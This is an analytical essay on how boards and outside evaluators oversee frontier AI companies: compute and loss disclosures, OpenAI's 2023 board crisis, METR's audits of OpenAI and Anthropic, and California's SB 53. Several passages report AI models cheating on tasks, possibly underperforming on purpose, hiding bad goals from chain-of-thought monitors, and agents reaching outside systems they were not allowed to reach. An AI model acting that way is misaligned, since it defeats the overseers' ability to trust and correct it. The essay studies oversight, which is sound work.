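Compute figures inform decisions about training, and legislators use them too. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. But total compute does not show how much the company gained from it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed amount of compute, better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models.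 Still, a board that saw a flat compute budget could easily conclude, wrongly, that capability was flat too. Seeing the model's weights wouldn't help the board avoid this mistake. Seeing the training code might, if a director could read it, but the company could instead report its own estimate of the efficiency gain without disclosing how it achieved the gain.

Compute records can show whether a company kept a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over four years it would give its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the company never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. An allocation log would have shown whether this was true without revealing any research. Because the pledge was based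 on the computing power secured by July 2023, its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If the total grew fourfold each year, the pledged amount would be 5% of it after one year and 1.25% after two. A director who remembered the pledge as "20% of compute" would greatly overestimate what the team was due.

Dates and approvals show whether the company reviewed a model before using or releasing it. They don't show whether the review was any good, though comparing two dates sometimes gives a strong hint. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The date of the invitation suggests that the reviewers were under pressure to say yes,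 which a board could not see from a record that said only "approved", even if that record was accurate. A release date can mislead if it refers only to the public launch, because employees or a partner may have been using the model for months by then.

Incident records help a board decide whether to pause, tighten safeguards or notify the authorities. They include only what someone noticed, so the number of incidents recorded depends partly on how closely a company is looking. Suppose a company detects 10% of its 500 incidents one year and 60% of its 400 incidents the next. Its recorded incidents rise from 50 to 240, although the true number fell. A board that punished managers for the increase would be rewarding poor monitoring. The times within a record are often more useful than the total. When an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, the job kept running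 for hours after the first alert. A director can see from that delay that the company needed a faster way to stop a job, without access to the weights or the code.

### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

The best-known failure of board oversight at an AI company was largely a dispute about this kind of record. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, gave some of the reasons on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said the board got no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

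OpenAI responded that the ChatGPT launch had seemed minor. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This explains why executives might not have thought to consult the board, but it does not contradict Toner's account. It also suggests that the board did not need access to the weights, since outsiders could already use the underlying model. The only new facts were the free chat interface and its launch date, which OpenAI could have sent the directors in an email.

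It is less certain that an email would have changed anything, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted how popular ChatGPT would become. Directors given the same modest forecast would probably have let the launch go ahead, but they could have asked what the company would do if the forecast was wrong.

The dispute over safety approvals is more serious. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022 at which directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4. Altman said that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved all three. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The independent directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in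 a hallway, after a six-hour meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

To find out about either matter, the directors needed a list of approvals and a list of the places where GPT-4 was running. A copy of the model's weights would not have helped. Someone would have had to test the two unapproved additions to find out whether they were dangerous, but that question arises only once a board knows that nobody has approved them.

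OpenAI presented its Startup Fund as a company fund that invested outside investors' money in young AI companies, but Altman, the chief executive, legally controlled it until 2024. The fund's legal papers would have shown directors who controlled it. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund. Even if he never stood to gain, the arrangement mattered to directors who were relying on his statements that he had no financial stake in OpenAI.

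After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated his dismissal for a committee led by Taylor and Summers. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Stokel-Walker cites this finding as evidence against safety concerns as the cause. WilmerHale also concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that the directors had acted too quickly and without a full inquiry.

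The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner complained that the board couldn't tell how well the safety processes worked. A director can believe that the current product is harmless and still decide that the chief executive's reports about safety are unreliable. It is still disputed whether the inaccuracies were deliberate and whether they were serious enough to justify dismissal. Outsiders can't easily decide either question without the documents behind the summary.

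By the autumn of 2023 the directors had much better information, because senior employees chose to speak to them. Toner said that two executives had come to the board with screenshots and accounts of their experiences. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the independent directors a long memo about Altman, and later testified that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

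The board still lost. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and they gave the staff almost no evidence for their decision. Better records might have led to the confrontation sooner or let the board settle for something milder than dismissal, but the employees could still have left. Having the model weights would not have given the board more leverage, because it already controlled the company that owned them.

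### What one series of numbers reveals

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). AI companies had seldom shared these numbers. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using the loss as a basis for common limits. A company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

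Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a text gives:

*loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)*

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI used text from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data, so that a model could not do well by memorising it.

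Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. In other words, the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 17% a year after it.

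This information is very useful to a board, and disclosing it carries only a modest competitive risk. A board can see from the numbers that something about OpenAI's pretraining changed in early 2026, but not what changed. Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but a competitor can't rebuild a training method from its loss. A director who saw the line starting to bend would have had good reason to ask whether safety work was keeping up.

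A year earlier, the same series could have badly misled that director into thinking the company had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming, mainly because of the training that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

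This weakness matters for Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and pointing out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. A company at its limit could put more effort into that stage, which has its own alignment problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much capability can improve without a lower loss, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on loss might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to the leading companies, especially if a cap led them to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

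The bend itself is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on how the text is split. OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text was small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The steep part covers less than a year, and a release date is only a rough guide to when the company trained a model.

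If the change is real, its cause is still uncertain. AI systems may now be speeding up the research that produces the next models, which many people consider the most important risk of all. A more ordinary possibility, suggested by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of spare compute. gw doesn't insist that this happened, only that analysts should rule it out before they accept a more dramatic explanation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would help here. If the newer models simply used much more compute, that would largely explain the bend.

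The difference could decide whether a company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the best rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research. A loss curve is evidence for the first condition but provides little evidence for the second.

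To learn what caused the bend, a board would need the date and compute of each run and an honest account from the researchers of what they changed. An outside expert with the weights could recompute the loss on fresh text to check whether the bend was an artefact. That would be useful, but it wouldn't tell the expert why the bend happened. The training code might show the improvements, but not whether a person or an AI thought of them.

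Companies may treat this kind of evidence as highly confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

### What directors are entitled to see

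OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court called a director's right to information essentially unfettered.

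Under *Kalisman*, however, a company can withhold confidential legal advice from a director if the director agreed to that in advance, if the board has openly set up a committee to handle the matter, or if the director and the company have become clear opponents. The court can also attach conditions to access, and might let a director read a sensitive file only on the company's premises. Whether "books and records" could include a model's weights appears to be untested. Time is also a practical limit, because even a quick lawsuit takes weeks or months, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that companies release a major model roughly every 110 days.

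OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has further rights, but they partly depend on what the company tells others. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the commercial board, but the Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the memorandum with California's attorney general lets him attend all of that board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, also observes the commercial board, according to Stokel-Walker.

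An observer learns what the commercial directors learn, so Kolter and Christiano will miss anything managers leave out of the board papers unless they ask. They are better placed than the directors of 2022, because the committee can halt a release and can presumably hold it until it gets an answer. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it was very hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

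At Anthropic, the people charged with protecting the mission are a step further from the company's records. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through special shares that carry no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, and the most obvious way is through the directors it elects.

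Those directors have the full right to inspect Anthropic's records under Delaware law, but the trustees do not because they are not directors. As a shareholder, the trust can request some documents, but since 2025 Delaware has largely limited shareholders to formal papers such as minutes and material prepared for the board. A private agreement may give the trustees more access. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. But loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted in early October that the trust's governing agreement was not public. At that time, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, and the chief executive could break a tie among the six remaining directors.

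Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust. If so, trustees who discovered a serious problem could end up like OpenAI's directors in 2023, with a good case but too little support inside the company.

### Knowing what to ask

A right to inspect records helps only a director who suspects there is something to find. Toner caught the discrepancy over GPT-4's approvals by asking for the documents, and she knew to ask because Altman had mentioned the approvals. Nobody had mentioned India, so no director had a reason to ask about it.

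Delaware's courts have dealt with a similar problem at an ice cream company. In 2015, a listeria outbreak from Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board's minutes showed no sign that directors had heard about them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead because the board appeared to have no system for learning about food safety, the most important risk to a company that made only food. Under this line of cases, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a way for such information to reach them, and they can't use ignorance as a defense if they made no such effort.

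For an AI company, such an arrangement could consist largely of standing questions that managers must answer each time they send the board a record:

| What the board receives | What managers should add |
|---|---|
| An evaluation result | Which version the testers used, for how long and with what tools; which other results the company has |
| A compute figure | How much further the same compute goes than a year ago; how much went to reinforcement learning |
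| An approval | When the reviewers finished, what they refused, and whether the company had already fixed a launch date |
| An incident record | How staff found the incident, how long it lasted, and which activity nobody monitors |

Directors don't need to handle weights or code to get any of these answers, but the board needs someone who understands how companies train and test models to write the questions. Without such a person, it may keep asking about last year's risks. In 2024, for example, a sensible list of questions might have covered pretraining loss and compute but left out reinforcement learning, just as reinforcement learning became the main source of progress.

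Employees can fill some of the gaps, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, but a board shouldn't have to rely on chance hallway conversations. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The company must share those reports and its responses with its directors at least once a quarter, even if no director asks.

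## How far overseers can rely on a company's own reports

A director who asks the right question still has to decide whether to believe the answer, which usually comes from people who built the model or ran the tests. The separation claim's third premise is that overseers can rely on such answers. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which has reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety claims since 2025 and published much of what it saw, what it doubted and what it could not check.

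### Attestation, review and verification

Suppose a company states that it never trained a model to make its chain of thought look harmless. The statement matters because such training could teach the model to hide bad intentions. An overseer who accepts the company's formal statement without checking it is relying on an attestation. If the company explains why it believes the statement, the overseer can check the reasoning for gaps while taking the facts as given. Verification means checking the statement against evidence that the company did not select, such as the complete training records or private interviews with the engineers.

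An attestation is still useful because someone at the company has to look up the answer before signing, and a later investigator can compare a precise statement with the facts. But an overseer who has only attestations and a well-argued report has not verified any of the company's claims.

Accountants make a related distinction between reasonable and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is the standard for annual accounts. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states that the accounts are fair. Limited assurance is common for half-yearly or quarterly figures. The auditor mostly asks questions and looks for anomalies, and concludes only that nothing suggested the figures were wrong. Gomez and colleagues apply this distinction to AI companies. They argue that auditors need a minimum of access to give reasonable assurance, and that those who don't get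 it should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the first level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

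### What each class of information can establish

How much assurance an auditor can give depends on the kind of information the company shares. Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed four classes in 2025, for outside reviews of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Gomez and colleagues adapted them for internal auditors:

| Class | Examples | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
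|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Who is responsible and what the company intends | Whether anyone follows the policies |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether a test or safeguard is well designed | Whether it works in practice |
| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff do what the procedures require | How dangerous the model is |
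| Technical | Weights, logs, detailed test results, code | How the model and its safeguards behave | Whether managers made sound decisions about them |

Information further down the table is generally more sensitive, and it is harder for a company to make it look good while failing in practice. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed flaws it knew about. An auditor with only structural and procedural information could have missed the problem. Audits of Boeing's 737 MAX production found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures, which auditors could discover only by examining the work itself.

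A description of a company's methods can be enough when the claim being checked is narrow. OpenAI asked METR to review how it had tested whether someone could make gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish, dangerous by training it further. METR read about the method and recommended improvements without handling the weights. It could judge whether the method was sensible, but not whether OpenAI had carried it out correctly.

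The metadata that boards receive comes from several of these classes. Approvals are mostly structural, incident records are operational, and test scores summarise technical evidence. A director who sees a score but not the logs behind it is relying on someone else's reading of them, so for that director the score is an attestation.

### The assurance checklist

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 combined its own tests with OpenAI's assurances. METR tested GPT-5 on software tasks before release and used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

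That conclusion depended on facts about GPT-5's training that METR couldn't observe. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, a transcript without them would have been weak evidence that the model had none. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its analysis and asked the company to confirm them. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR did not publish the checklist's details or exact wording at the time. Sato, a METR employee, listed these among the redactions to the report and said that none of them affected the report's conclusions.

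METR did publish the text of a similar checklist two months later, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- no training had silently reduced a dangerous ability;
- the model had no unusual features that METR had not heard about;
- training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought;
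- METR's access was good enough to draw out about the best performance that Anthropic had seen.

Several items concern only what the company knows. In one, the company confirms that there is "no known reason" for the model's reasoning to look misleadingly innocent. A company that never looked for such a reason can truthfully confirm this even if one exists.

Anthropic first answered the checklist by saying that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR does not suggest that the first answer was dishonest, but it was wrong or at least overconfident, and Anthropic corrected it after someone who understood the subject asked a follow-up question.

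The correction was relevant to one of METR's main disagreements with Anthropic. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 could not plan sabotage on complex tasks without leaving signs in its reasoning. METR replied that a model might learn in training not to write about bad goals, and so pursue them "instinctually". METR said this was more plausible if training had discouraged such writing.

### One interview and an unchecked estimate

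In other respects, METR saw much more of Anthropic's evidence than it would have seen from the checklist alone. It read the unredacted risk report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from alignment tests, and the internal evidence that the model was below one of the company's danger thresholds. It also got permission to discuss an early version of the model with Apollo Research, which had tested it.

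METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR thought the redactions were reasonable and that the public version marked them accurately, so a reader who trusts METR knows where material was removed.

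The only redacted material that affected METR's judgement concerned how the models compared with one another. It included estimates of effective compute, which is the computing power a run would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. These estimates helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability between models. METR said that it could not directly check them, so it had to trust Anthropic, and the public, who could not see the estimates, had to rely on METR's account.

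METR tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is a weak check, and METR warned at publication that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. The review is good evidence that Anthropic's conclusions followed from the facts it reported, but much weaker evidence that those facts were correct.

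### The right conclusion from poor evidence

In 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic argument, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. This time it found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier finding that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

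METR could find most of these faults by reading carefully. The survey responses may all have been sincere, and apart from the miscount, Anthropic may have reported them correctly. But even accurate survey results revealed little about the risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that some of the other evidence was confidential, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen parts of it through other projects.

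METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. By then the model was on sale, METR had tested it, and nobody had publicly reported that it was automating a key field of research. In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report for the same model, METR also agreed with the overall conclusion but called several supporting claims weak. It was more confident in that conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

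Both agreements therefore rested partly on evidence from outside the company. An overseer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet, and if the model stays inside the company, it may never exist. A weak report is more dangerous in those cases because the overseer has less other evidence to make up for it.

### An assessment the public could not check

In its deepest review, from August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, including some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that its team saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement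 learning, computing budgets, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

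An outsider who sees only the public evidence could easily arrive at a lower figure. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of it from readers. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether a finding depended significantly on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see how much they still had to take on trust.

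The access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was its warning threshold (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

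The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was below the threshold. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and readers could not tell how close the call was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A board that received only the public wording might reasonably have postponed a discussion it needed to have immediately.

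### Four ways a report can fail

These cases show that a report can mislead an overseer even if everyone involved is honest. The remedy depends on what went wrong:

| How the report fails | Main remedy | Access the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Original records, private interviews, penalties, protection for whistleblowers | Records and staff |
| Selective statement | Questions set by the overseer; complete results instead of highlights | Unredacted documents and data |
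| Weak inference from true data | A critical expert reader | Little, if the report shows its data |
| Ignorance inside the company | New tests, better monitoring, outside investigation | Often logs, training records or the model itself |

Overseers can often catch a false statement by checking records, as Helen Toner did when she asked for the documents behind GPT-4's approvals. A selective statement is harder to catch because every sentence in it may be true. METR had to read the private version to see that Anthropic's August wording left something out.

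The claim that overseers can learn what they need without access to the models is weakest when the company doesn't have the information either. People with access can report only what they know, and OpenAI, for instance, was late to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If nobody at the company has the answer, asking for another signed statement doesn't help.

A company's failure to notice problems can mislead overseers more often than its lies do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 cases, a company's training has made the chain of thought untrustworthy. The company reports the problem in 100 of these cases. In the other 100 it says there is no problem, lying in 20 and failing to notice the problem in 80. In the remaining 800 cases it correctly says there is no problem. An overseer who believes the company when it says "no problem" will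 therefore be wrong in 100 of 900 cases, or 11%. Penalties that ended all lying would lower this only to 80 of 880, or 9%. If the company instead found and reported every problem it now misses, but still lied in the same 20 cases, the figure would fall to 20 of 820, or 2.4%.

Nobody knows how often companies' reports mislead because of dishonesty rather than ignorance, selective reporting or weak reasoning, and the proportions surely vary between companies. Penalties would do more good if there were more dishonesty and less ignorance. METR's published reviews contain clearer examples of ignorance, selective reporting and weak reasoning than of lying, but this may be partly because METR's methods are poor at detecting lies.

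Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that checking companies' statements should be the priority, arguing that what companies say about the danger of losing control of AI is mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence by forming and testing their own hypotheses about a model. This would address ignorance directly, and it would require more from a company than handing over files. If Cotra is right, the third premise may sometimes be premature, because nobody yet knows how to write the report an overseer would rely on.

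### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It also prohibits developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

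Because the ban covers "misleading" statements, it can apply to a selective statement as well as a lie. But the law excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception would probably protect an answer like Anthropic's first one about training pressure. A sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be hard to challenge when the company's central estimate was below two. The law does much less about weak reasoning or honest ignorance than about dishonesty.

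The penalties are modest. Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per violation. Securities law may more strongly deter a company that sells shares to the public, because investors can sue over a material misstatement in its prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

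SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This gives the state information about models that have no public system card. But the company writes the summary, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. The act also doesn't let the state demand access to the model to check the summary, a power the European Commission has under EU law.

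Whistleblowers can supply some of the missing verification. The act forbids a company to stop employees who work on severe risks from telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation, or to punish them for doing so. A false company report usually stays hidden only if several people keep quiet, so this protection makes exposure more likely even if few employees use it. It covers only staff who work on those risks, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking.

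SB 53 lets companies protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by redacting the documents it makes them publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Legislators dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030 before they passed the bill. The act does not specify what an outside evaluator may publish, which leaves the matter to private contracts.

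### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts to reports as a way to protect confidential information. METR's (2026) note on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

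A company has a fair reason to check a report for secrets, but a right to approve the report can also let it influence the conclusions. In the 2025 sabotage review, METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. But an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its next project may soften a criticism before the company sees it, and that would not show up in a redaction notice.

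Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic argued that some safety-relevant information can't be made public because it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The acceleration assessment followed in November. Its redaction terms are clearer than a simple right of approval, but most of the best evidence was still not public.

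Cotra argues that this matters even if METR is entirely trustworthy. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to hire a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could make the difficult scientific judgements themselves. Other companies could also learn which safety methods work. However, Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping rivals speed up. That aim conflicts with publication most over evidence about training, which is where METR most needed readers to trust it.

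Legislators have not been able to see the redacted evidence either. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz argues that the US Congress should subpoena the full report.

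OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If the auditors' contracts allow them only to read company documents, they will mostly be able to offer only limited assurance. To offer more, they will need to choose some of their own evidence and tell at least the board when the company refuses to provide it.

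## Risks that can be judged only by running the model

An auditor can check what a company did by examining its records, but no record shows what a new model could do for a determined attacker until someone has tried to make the model do it. The separation claim's second premise, that people with access can report the relevant facts, assumes that someone already has those facts. Testers have to establish the facts about dangerous capabilities by running the model, and the results depend on choices they make during testing. The premise therefore fails for overseers whose job is to judge what the model can do, but not for those who only use that judgement.

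### Why a score is a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers raise this bound through elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance.

The number of times testers run a model can strongly affect whether they discover what it can do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had broken through before. The model broke through in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If 30% is the true success rate, a single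 attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail 34% of the time.

Repeated failure is weaker evidence than it looks. After *n* failures and no successes, the highest success rate *p* that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is the solution of:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

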